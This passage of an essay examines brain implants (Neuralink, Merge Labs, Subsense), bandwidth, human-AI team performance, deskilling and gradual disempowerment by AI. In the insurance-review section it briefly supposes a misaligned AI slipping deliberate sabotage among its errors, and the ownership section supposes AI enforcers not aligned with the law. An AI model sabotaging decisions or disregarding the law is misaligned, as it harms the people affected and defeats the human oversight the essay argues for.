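### Neuralink, Merge Labs and Subsense

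Neuralink has made the most progress in turning such implants into a product. Its device sits in the skull and needs no wires through the skin, an advantage over T15's. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start LINK, a pivotal trial in people with ALS, as Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. A pivotal trial is the late-stage test a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Neuralink said that more than 30 people had taken part in its work. The device is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

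Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse convey 8 to 10 bits a second, that several participants in its trials have matched this, and that one passed 10 bits in his first week. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words a minute in a speech trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In October it announced another performance record, based on software trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, as The News International reported in *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

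Neuralink reported these figures itself, and several of them are personal bests. Card and colleagues published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal and gave averages over months of use. Their cursor result was much lower, at 2.9 bits a second. T15 had to select the right square from a grid of 196. Each correct selection conveyed about 7.6 bits, so he made one roughly every 2.6 seconds. At 10 bits a second, each would have taken about three-quarters of a second. Neuralink's figures are a considerable advance if independent researchers can reproduce them.

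Surgery does not always bring an advantage, however. With larger target squares, T15 managed 1.7 bits a second with the implant and 2.6 with an eye tracker. The implant was clearly better only when the targets were small.

The hardware has also had problems. In the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, several of the threads that carry the electrodes pulled back after surgery, as Popular Science reported in *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. It later reported the second patient's result in *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that after it made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people, and that it has recorded no serious adverse effects from the device.

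Sam Altman's company Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) gives its goal as connecting people and AI seamlessly. Its founders think that electrodes reach too few neurons and do too much damage, so they want to read the brain with ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into tissue, and to add proteins that make the activity of neurons easier to detect. One founder says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound can resolve details of a hundred microns. A cube of cortex that size holds perhaps a few dozen neurons, so the method would depend heavily on the proteins.

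Merge Labs has not said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory assumes the company would use gene therapy, but reports that no existing therapy spreads widely enough and that a dose for one adult might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yang and colleagues found that ultrasound studies had mapped where language activity occurs but had not yet shown that ultrasound could decode its content. Merge Labs expects the work to take many years.

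Subsense, the nanoparticle company that Kurzweil has joined as a product and vision advisor, has raised $27 million. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale the particles, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The company is experimenting on mice and has shown a non-working prototype of the cap. The particles are much simpler than the nanobots Kurzweil expects in the 2030s, and although his joining the company shows his enthusiasm, it isn't evidence that the nanobots will arrive by then.

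### Restored function and raised intelligence

Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Before his implant, he worked a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant only sends his intended movements to a computer, so he reads a chatbot's answers like everyone else. But Ashlee Vance's LIFE cover story *The Merge* describes him as "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", with AI fused into his brain.

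The implant has given him back his independence, a very large benefit, and he has returned to university to study neuroscience. It has not been shown to make him better at the subject. None of the speech and typing studies above was designed to raise intelligence or measured whether it had risen.

Memory research comes closer to augmentation. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Their system stimulated the brain when its activity suggested that the patient was about to fail to store a word. Recall improved by about 15%. The device both read from the brain and wrote to it to help with a mental task. But remembering more words from a list is a long way from solving harder problems, and people with epilepsy often have memory trouble, so the stimulation may have made up for a deficit.

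Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, says that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum". A device that restores a function can sometimes surpass the original. Wheelchair racers, for example, finish marathons well ahead of the fastest runners, because wheels are a better way of covering a road than legs. T15's implant, by contrast, gives him a new way to express sentences that he still has to compose. To surpass ordinary thinking, an implant would have to supply some of the thinking, and the speech trials provide little evidence about whether that is possible.

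### Ten bits a second

Musk bases his case for a faster link on the claim that people produce only about ten bits a second. The Caltech scientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reached the same number in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), but concluded that a faster link would not help.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. But English is much more predictable. For example, a reader who sees "th" will usually guess "e". In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and his results suggest that each character carries roughly one bit. A fast typist typing 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces about ten bits a second.

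Zheng and Meister applied similar reasoning to different skills. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. An expert who solves the cube blindfolded first studies it for about five and a half seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. Memory contests and video games give figures of the same order. The senses gather something like a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

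The same conversion works for implants:

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| T15's head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| T15's speech implant in daily life | 56 | 4.7 |
| Willett and colleagues' speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Metzger and colleagues' speech implant | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |

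The table overstates the speed of the 2023 implants because it ignores errors. If only correct words count, the implant that produced 62 words a minute drops from 5.2 bits a second to about 3.9. A healthy person would do better to send words to an AI by talking.

Cursor scores don't belong in this table because they are calculated differently, although the unit is the same. The squares in a cursor test light up at random, so every choice counts in full, whereas the figures for text leave out whatever a reader could have guessed. Typing at 40 words a minute comes to 3.3 bits a second by the table's method, but nearly 16 if each letter counts as 4.7 bits. Neuralink's 10 bits a second therefore doesn't mean that its users express themselves as fast as someone typing 120 words a minute.

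Zheng and Meister think the limit lies in the brain, which seems to follow only one train of thought at a time. If so, a higher-bandwidth link would have little more to carry, and a telephone would serve Musk about as well. T15's results fit this idea only partly. His electrodes take 7.7 million readings a second and yield less than five bits a second of language, so they are hardly the bottleneck. But his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute when he stopped trying to use his voice, so his body had been slowing him down. An implant can remove that kind of limit, but no result in the table shows one letting a person communicate faster than ordinary speech.

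In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the ten-bit figure leaves out the control of the body. Someone running down a rocky path, for example, constantly makes fine corrections without thinking about them. This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of everything the brain does. It matters less for the merge, since few people want an implant to send such unconscious corrections to an AI.

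The figure also depends on how one measures information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. They discounted only what could be predicted from the previous syllable, while Shannon's guessers could use all the preceding text. Even 39 bits a second is very slow for a computer, so Musk's contrast still holds.

More seriously, bits per second do not measure the quality of thinking. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a move carries about five bits whether a grandmaster has studied the board for ten minutes or a beginner has moved at random. The grandmaster's rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but an implant that sent her moves a thousand times faster would not improve her play.

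A faster connection between the brain and an AI may save little time in an ordinary exchange. Suppose a woman asks a question in 30 words, reads a 300-word answer, and thinks about it for five minutes. Speaking takes her about 11 seconds, and reading takes about 75 at a normal pace. An implant that sent her question instantly would shorten the whole exchange by 3%. One that also delivered the answer instantly would shorten it by 22%, but only if she understood the answer as soon as it arrived. To save much more, the implant would have to speed up her thinking.

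### The bonobo with a perfect implant

The neurologist Mijail Serruya goes further in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, an essay he published as mdserruya. Bonobos see, hear and move their hands about as fast as people do, so their senses and muscles give them effectively the same bandwidth as ours. Their brains differ from ours, including in the circuits for language and planning. "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo," he writes. He compares adding channels to adding USB ports to a computer, which does not change its processor.

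The comparison shows that bandwidth is not sufficient for human intelligence, but more bandwidth might still help someone who already has a human brain. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, yet writing and libraries have greatly extended what a person can work out. What someone can do depends partly on what the interface connects them to. A bonobo would get little from a library because it cannot read, but a person might be able to use a superhuman AI in ways that no bonobo could.

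Advocates of bandwidth can also reply that Serruya counts only the channels into and out of the brain. The channels inside it have far more bandwidth, and they seem to matter a great deal. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut them to treat severe epilepsy, visual information that reaches one half may no longer reach the other. Long-range wiring also takes up a much larger share of the human brain than of a rodent's. An implant that connected an AI to the cortex as richly as the two halves connect to each other would change how the brain itself processes information, not just add another channel into and out of it.

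This seems the best defence of the bandwidth view, but it means that advocates would have to build something like an extra part of the brain rather than a replacement for the keyboard. The brain's two halves work together partly because they are made of the same tissue and developed together. Serruya himself thinks augmentation would require a parallel system that has the right circuits and develops alongside the brain over time. An AI connected to an adult's brain in an afternoon would be wired to it but would not have developed with it.

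A wide link might also be useful without making the person any cleverer, because most of the gain could go to the AI. A radiologist may feel uneasy about a scan before she can say why. If a device could detect her unease and show the AI which part of the image caused it, the AI would gain information that she could not have typed. Today's speech implants do nothing like this, but Kunz and colleagues' results show that brain signals can reveal some things people have not chosen to say.

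### Electrodes and added tissue

T15's implant has 256 electrodes. Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would take a million connections, about 4,000 times as many. The figure is only a guess, and it is for connections between brain areas, so a link to an AI might need more or fewer.

More electrodes do not always help, and their number was not the main constraint on Arbaugh's cursor control. The enthusiast site ElonX reports in *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* that he reached 9.5 bits a second with about 15% of his electrodes working, which would be roughly 150 out of 1,024. Decoding speech may need more electrodes. Willett and colleagues used two arrays, half as many as T15's system uses, and had a far higher error rate. But the two systems also used different software in different people, so it is hard to say how much the extra arrays contributed.

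Paradromics, another implant company, claims in *Clinical Study* that its device can carry more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The figure comes from benchmark tests of the hardware and is not the speed at which a patient communicates. If the figure is right, engineers can already build a channel that carries information many times faster than ordinary speech, and the difficulty is finding something useful to send through it.

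Tissue damage is a further limit. Benson-Tilsen says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and he calls the ratio of neurons killed to neurons recorded the butcher number. If each of a million electrodes killed ten neurons, the total would be ten million, or about one in 8,600 of the brain's neurons, but the losses would be concentrated in places the surgeon had chosen because they were important for thinking. Scar tissue also weakens the signal over time. Merge Labs and Subsense are trying to avoid both problems, but their methods hardly exist yet.

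Even a perfect interface might leave people unable to keep up. In a simple model from *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) argues that machines can raise a person's total processing capacity without limit, but not her capacity for authentic consent, or decisions that are really her own. His key assumption is that the processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. If the brain's capacity is Φ and the flow of information between brain and machine is F, then F cannot exceed Φ, because the brain has to handle that flow. The amount of deciding she can do is a function g(Φ, F) that rises with both, so it can never exceed g(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine is.

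Kitamura proposes getting around the ceiling by increasing Φ with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He assumes that the added tissue counts as part of the user's brain, that there is no limit to how much she can have, and that more of it puts her identity at greater risk. Because of that risk, he favours combining some tissue with a machine. An interface alone is enough to compete with AI until AI passes the ceiling, and after that only people with extra tissue can compete.

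The model contains no data, and its main result follows almost directly from how it defines the user. The ceiling would disappear if a chip could be part of the user's brain, as Ana's chips might be, and would return if an organoid could not. Kitamura's assumption that people must process more to consent as AI becomes more capable is also questionable, because a patient can authentically consent to an operation without following every step, provided she understands its purpose and has good reasons for trusting the surgeon.

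The organoids would also have to grow very fast. Kitamura assumes that AI improves exponentially, so a person who relied on added tissue would need to double her total capacity each time AI's capacity doubled. If capacity rises in proportion to weight, she would need well over a tonne of tissue after ten doublings. Combining the tissue with a machine would not help much, because in his model the machine cannot consent for her.

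There is little sign so far that such tissue would think. Serruya notes that in current demonstrations with neurons in a dish, one computer encodes the input, another decodes the output, and most of the learning happens in the decoder. People who add an organoid to avoid depending on a machine might still depend on one.

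## Whether people add anything once the AI is better

Even an implant that worked perfectly would not put its owner in charge. If the AI in a merged mind thinks better than the person does, she keeps a say only if she contributes something the AI lacks or has the final decision regardless. Most advocates of merging rely on the first. Chess players have been testing whether people can still contribute for nearly thirty years, by continuing to work with computers after computers started to beat them.

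### Mixed teams in chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), supporters expected the engine to calculate and check for mistakes while the person judged the position and made plans.

Freestyle chess allowed any combination of people and engines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a huge chess computer, entered an online freestyle tournament in June 2005 and both went out before the quarter-finals. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Then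 two amateurs from New Hampshire won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Using three ordinary computers and four engines, they beat a grandmaster and his strong partner by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points higher than they were. Without help, a player that far behind would expect to score about one point in 300 games. Kasparov later concluded that skill in managing several engines could make up for weakness at chess.

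Two years later the advantage was less clear. A 32-processor machine playing alone came first in a field of 112, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the machine finished sixth in the final, which a married couple of strong players won. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a stronger engine to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he found that teams supplied 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger engine's choice, but that their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

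Engines have improved enormously since then. The most useful recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, whose players have days to choose each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that as late as 2017 he could beat a strong opponent with an opening idea he had thought of himself and checked by computer. By the championship final, he was looking for plans too long for an engine to find. In one game he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance a pawn by a single square. He thought he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules make a draw. He took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In the 1960s, before engines,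 a champion had finished with twelve more wins than losses.

In the next final, it seems nobody won a game by playing better. Jouni (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, counted 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. Nine wins appeared in December, apparently because one finalist, Aleksandr Dronov, had died and his opponents received the points. A commenter in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, put the total at 126 draws and no decisive games. These are only forum counts, but they are consistent with the number of champions. Seventeen finalists play 136 games, so 126 draws would leave ten games, and ten players shared the title. If the counts are right, the only difference between the champions and the other finalists was that the champions had not finished their games with Dronov.

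These draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. Two perfect players might draw every game, and everyone in the final had access to much the same engines. In *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong discussion, a former highly ranked player argues that people still help by looking for mistakes in opening books and by comparing engines whose weaknesses they know. A fair test would match a champion and his computers against the same computers running unattended. But whatever the champion adds is now too small to show in the results of games between champions.

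Ciancarini and Pareschi think that once an engine is far stronger than its human partner, the human becomes an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve the engine's move and many to spoil it. They add that people may still be useful at a higher level, for example in choosing the engines, handling exceptions or setting the objective.

Chess is a poor guide to what people can add by choosing goals, because its rules fix the objective. Elsewhere people have to decide what they want. An AI might predict how a town will vote on building a road through its meadow, and might know far more than the voters about traffic, but the town still has to choose between the road and the meadow. However clever AI becomes, people can still contribute by saying what they want. They don't need an implant to do this, but saying what they want, like having a faster link to the AI, gives them control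 only if the AI obeys.

### Experiments outside chess

A person with an AI may do better than she did alone and still do worse than the AI would have done without her. Ciancarini and Pareschi therefore distinguish helping the person from synergy, which requires

P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)} > 0,

where P is performance, H the human and A the AI. If a doctor scores 60 alone and 75 with an AI that scores 80 by itself, the AI has raised her score by 15 points and she has lowered its score by 5. Most demonstrations of AI assistants report the first number, but only the second bears on whether a merged mind would have any use for its human part.

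Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

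The effect varied widely with the kind of task and with whether people or the AI were better to begin with. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, the combination lost 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

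One research group ran the same experiment on two tasks and got opposite results. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, people stop adding anything once AI is better than they are, which is when merging is supposed to become necessary.

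All these experiments predate today's models, and in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but too uncertain to show a benefit. The analysis also left out tasks that neither could do alone, where combining the two might be most valuable.

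More recent medical trials fit the general picture. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), a trial with 92 doctors, found that doctors with GPT-4 managed hypothetical cases better than doctors without it, but not detectably better than GPT-4 alone. For *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them.

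Advocates of merging can take some encouragement from Bean's result. Users often left out important symptoms or overlooked the right suggestion, and a closer link between person and AI might prevent both mistakes. A chatbot that asked better questions might also prevent them, and it wouldn't require surgery. In either case, the person would mainly supply facts about their own body, as patients do now, while the AI did the diagnosis.

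### A reviewer who makes things worse

Human review can increase errors even when the reviewer catches most of the AI's mistakes and rarely overrides its correct decisions. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches 60% of the errors, which fixes 30 claims. But she also overrides 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 errors. After her review, 58 claims are wrong instead of 50.

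The same reviewer would have been valuable when the AI was worse:

| AI errors in 1,000 claims | Errors repaired | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

However good the AI becomes, her review will leave at least 40 errors. In general, review helps only when c·e is greater than w·(1 − e), where e is the AI's error rate, c is the fraction of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the fraction of correct answers she overrides.

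She could reverse the result by becoming more accurate. If the AI makes 50 errors, she would need to catch more than 76% of them, or wrongly override fewer than about 3% of its correct decisions. It would be easier to give her fewer claims. If the AI could flag 100 doubtful claims that included 40 of its errors, and she reviewed only those with her current accuracy, she would correct 24 errors and introduce two or three, leaving about 28. This requires an AI that can identify when it is likely to be wrong. Ciancarini and Pareschi say researchers have studied this ability much less in artificial chess players than in human ones.

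The count also weights every error equally. If wrongly refusing a claim ruins a family and wrongly paying one costs the insurer a little money, a reviewer who prevents refusals may be worth having even if she raises the total number of errors. Likewise, if the AI is not fully aligned, one deliberate act of sabotage among the 50 errors could matter more than all the others, and a reviewer with a 60% chance of stopping it would be well worth keeping. So people can have good reason to keep a veto even after they stop improving the average decision.

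A merge might make the reviewer more accurate, but because an AI would supply part of her judgement, she would also tend to miss whatever it missed. Suppose her rate of wrong overrides fell from 4% to 1%, and her rate of catching errors fell from 60% to 20%. She would correct 10 wrong claims and spoil about 10 right ones. On balance she would no longer do any damage, but she would be a weak check.

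### Whether relying on AI weakens skill

A reviewer's accuracy can also decline if she stops practising. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The two periods involved different patients, who weren't randomly assigned, and something else at the clinics could have changed, so the study suggests that using AI weakened the doctors' skills but doesn't prove it. If the insurance reviewer's catch rate also fell by about a fifth, her repairs would drop from 30 to 24.

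Randomized experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than classmates without one, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz shortly afterwards, against 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI programmer. Neither experiment followed people for years, and both measured failure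 to learn new skills rather than loss of existing ones.

People can also improve by studying an AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe work by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted ideas from AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on test positions without the machine's help. The sample was very small, but the result is striking because these players had very little left to learn from other humans.

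The design of ordinary AI tools, such as financial advice software and systems that help doctors with diagnoses, therefore matters a good deal. Erler and Müller discuss a proposal for an AI that questions its user like Socrates, so that she thinks more carefully about a moral choice instead of receiving an answer. This would be slower than being told what to do, and she might well prefer to be told, but she would get practice at judging for herself.

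Erler and Müller also want AI advisers to justify each recommendation in detail so that users can check it, but this helps only users who can tell a good justification from a bad one. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### What people still do in AI research

AI companies have the best AI and a strong incentive to use it, so their research shows what people can still contribute. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and they lead or share the rest. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

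In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, the company says, "still set our research priorities". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. This figure does not measure how much the people added, because an intervention could be a crucial correction or a minor one.

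*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a small independent study, suggests that people still contribute judgement about what counts as a good result. The researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases can't establish how far the agents fall short, and the original authors were hardly neutral about their own questions. Still, the study fits OpenAI's account, in which people choose the questions and AI does much of the work.

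Nobody knows how long this division will last. Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so what people contribute today is weak evidence of what they will contribute in 2030. It is also unclear how much of their role depends on what they contribute and how much on their authority. OpenAI's managers may set its priorities because they choose better than an AI would, or because it is their company. As long as they choose better, no one has to test whether the second reason would be enough to keep them in that role.

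### Institutions that need people

The same question arises for whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they cannot run without human participation. Workers earn money, so companies make what workers want to buy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can often ignore them.

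If AI did the work, paid the taxes and staffed the police, every country might become like an oil state, with a government that no longer depended on its people. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, as companies and governments that kept people in important roles lost ground to those that didn't. Wages would be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. Taxing AI profits and distributing the money would help people buy things, but it would also make them depend on the government for income.

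Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the kinds of feedback that make matters worse. People notice what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations can cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. His objection gives good reason to doubt that societies would drift quietly into powerlessness, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they start. Opposition would therefore be most likely to succeed early, when the danger still looked remote.

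Augmentation could restore the need for people, at least for a while. Suppose a tax office's AI handles 900 of every 1,000 cases correctly alone, and 980 with help from augmented inspectors. The office has a strong reason to keep the inspectors, and the government has a reason to keep them content. If the next AI handles 970 alone and 985 with their help, they add 15 cases instead of 80. Once the AI handles 990 alone, the same inspectors may reduce the total. To stay useful, they would have to improve their human abilities whenever the AI improved, because if all their improvement came from the AI in their implants, the office could run that AI without them.

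People might still find work after AI surpassed them at everything, because there may not be enough chips for AI to do every job. Companies would then use AI where they gained the most from it and hire people for the rest. But these jobs might not pay a living wage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, which would make food and housing expensive in an otherwise rich economy.

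Augmentation might also make only some people necessary. The government of an oil state can stay in power by keeping the army and a small elite loyal. Similarly, a government that needed only ten thousand augmented officials would have reason to treat them well, but it could neglect the millions of citizens whose work it no longer needed.

### Authority without usefulness

Many people already have power that does not depend on their being useful. A retired teacher who owns shares in a shipping company may know nothing about ships and add nothing to its profits, but she can still vote to replace the directors and is owed her share of any dividend the company declares. A citizen who cannot work has the same vote as a surgeon. If people owned the AI systems and the law required those systems to obey their owners, people could stay in charge while AI did everything better.

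This reply avoids the weakness in the argument that people must merge with AI to keep up, because shareholders don't have to think as fast as their directors. Competition need not remove shareholders either. Even if a company that hands every decision to AI beats one that doesn't, its profits still belong to its shareholders.

The teacher's rights, however, depend on other people. If the directors ignore her, she can go to a judge, and court officers will enforce the judgment. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property and revoked rights before, and they expect AI to take over much of the drafting, interpretation and enforcement of law. She would then rely on AI systems to enforce her rights against other AI systems. She might win every time if they were aligned with the law, but if they weren't, neither her shares nor an implant that made her a slightly better ship inspector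 would help her.

Ownership also protects only owners, and most people live mainly on their wages. If wages collapsed, they would depend on the generosity of those who owned the AI, or on laws that made them owners too. Kulveit and colleagues add that even people who stay rich could lose influence as AI systems come to make most economic decisions and control a growing share of resources. The teacher could receive larger dividends every year from a company whose activities she no longer understood, and she might have little idea what to vote for.

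Law and ownership could therefore keep people in charge without a merge, but only if AI reliably obeys the law and ordinary people own a share of it. Both conditions are easier to secure while governments still need taxpayers and soldiers can still refuse orders. If augmentation kept people useful for another twenty years, they could use their bargaining power to obtain rights that would outlast their usefulness.

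## Whether augmentation could arrive in time

Augmentation can protect people's bargaining power only if it arrives while AI still depends on them. The plan to raise smarter alignment researchers has a similar deadline, because they must finish their work before anyone builds a superintelligence. In November 2026 a well-known group of forecasters concluded that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Most kinds of augmentation still look decades away.

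### When each route might be ready

Nobody has a firm date for an implant that raises intelligence. Engineers would need to add far more connections, and neuroscientists would have to learn what to send through them. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a million connections would be needed, and thinks each tenfold increase in electrodes might take several years. Neuralink's implant has 1,024, so reaching a million would take three such increases. If each took four years, the hardware would be ready around 2038, and researchers could then begin to test whether it made anyone smarter. Those tests would be slow because a volunteer might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking. She might also get better at intelligence tests just through practice. Animal experiments would help only with checking safety, because no test of animal intelligence predicts much about ours.

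Editing the genes of adults would require the same slow experiments, after someone worked out how to deliver the editing tools throughout the brain. An adult's brain has also lost much of the flexibility that often lets a child's developing brain compensate for a small disturbance. Benson-Tilsen expects any method for adults to take decades unless someone funds a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would probably leave reprogenetics to join such a project. He expects whole brain emulation to take longer than reprogenetics.

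Reprogenetics comes closest to having a timetable. Benson-Tilsen thinks scientists could plausibly have the technology working in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. The lower figure is less than Merge Labs raised at its launch. Geneticists can study people already alive to learn which variants matter, and test most of the cell biology in animals, so they don't have to wait for one group of children to grow up before improving the method.

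The children would need about 20 years to grow up, bringing the total to 25 to 30 years, or 2051 to 2056 for a programme that began now. A commenter on *New cause area* allowed 20 to 25 years before such a child could be an active researcher, which could push the date past 2060. Benson-Tilsen's estimate also covers only the technical work. He expects regulatory obstacles, and few parents would use the method at first. One of his readers guessed that augmentation would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempted larger changes. The reader admitted that this was a wild guess, but the order of events seems realistic for an experiment on children.

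### When superhuman AI might arrive

Forecasts for AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, forecast when AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier.

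In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They focused on when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would be better than the top human experts at virtually every task. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

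The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a different definition. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked its panel members when most of them would agree that such a system existed.

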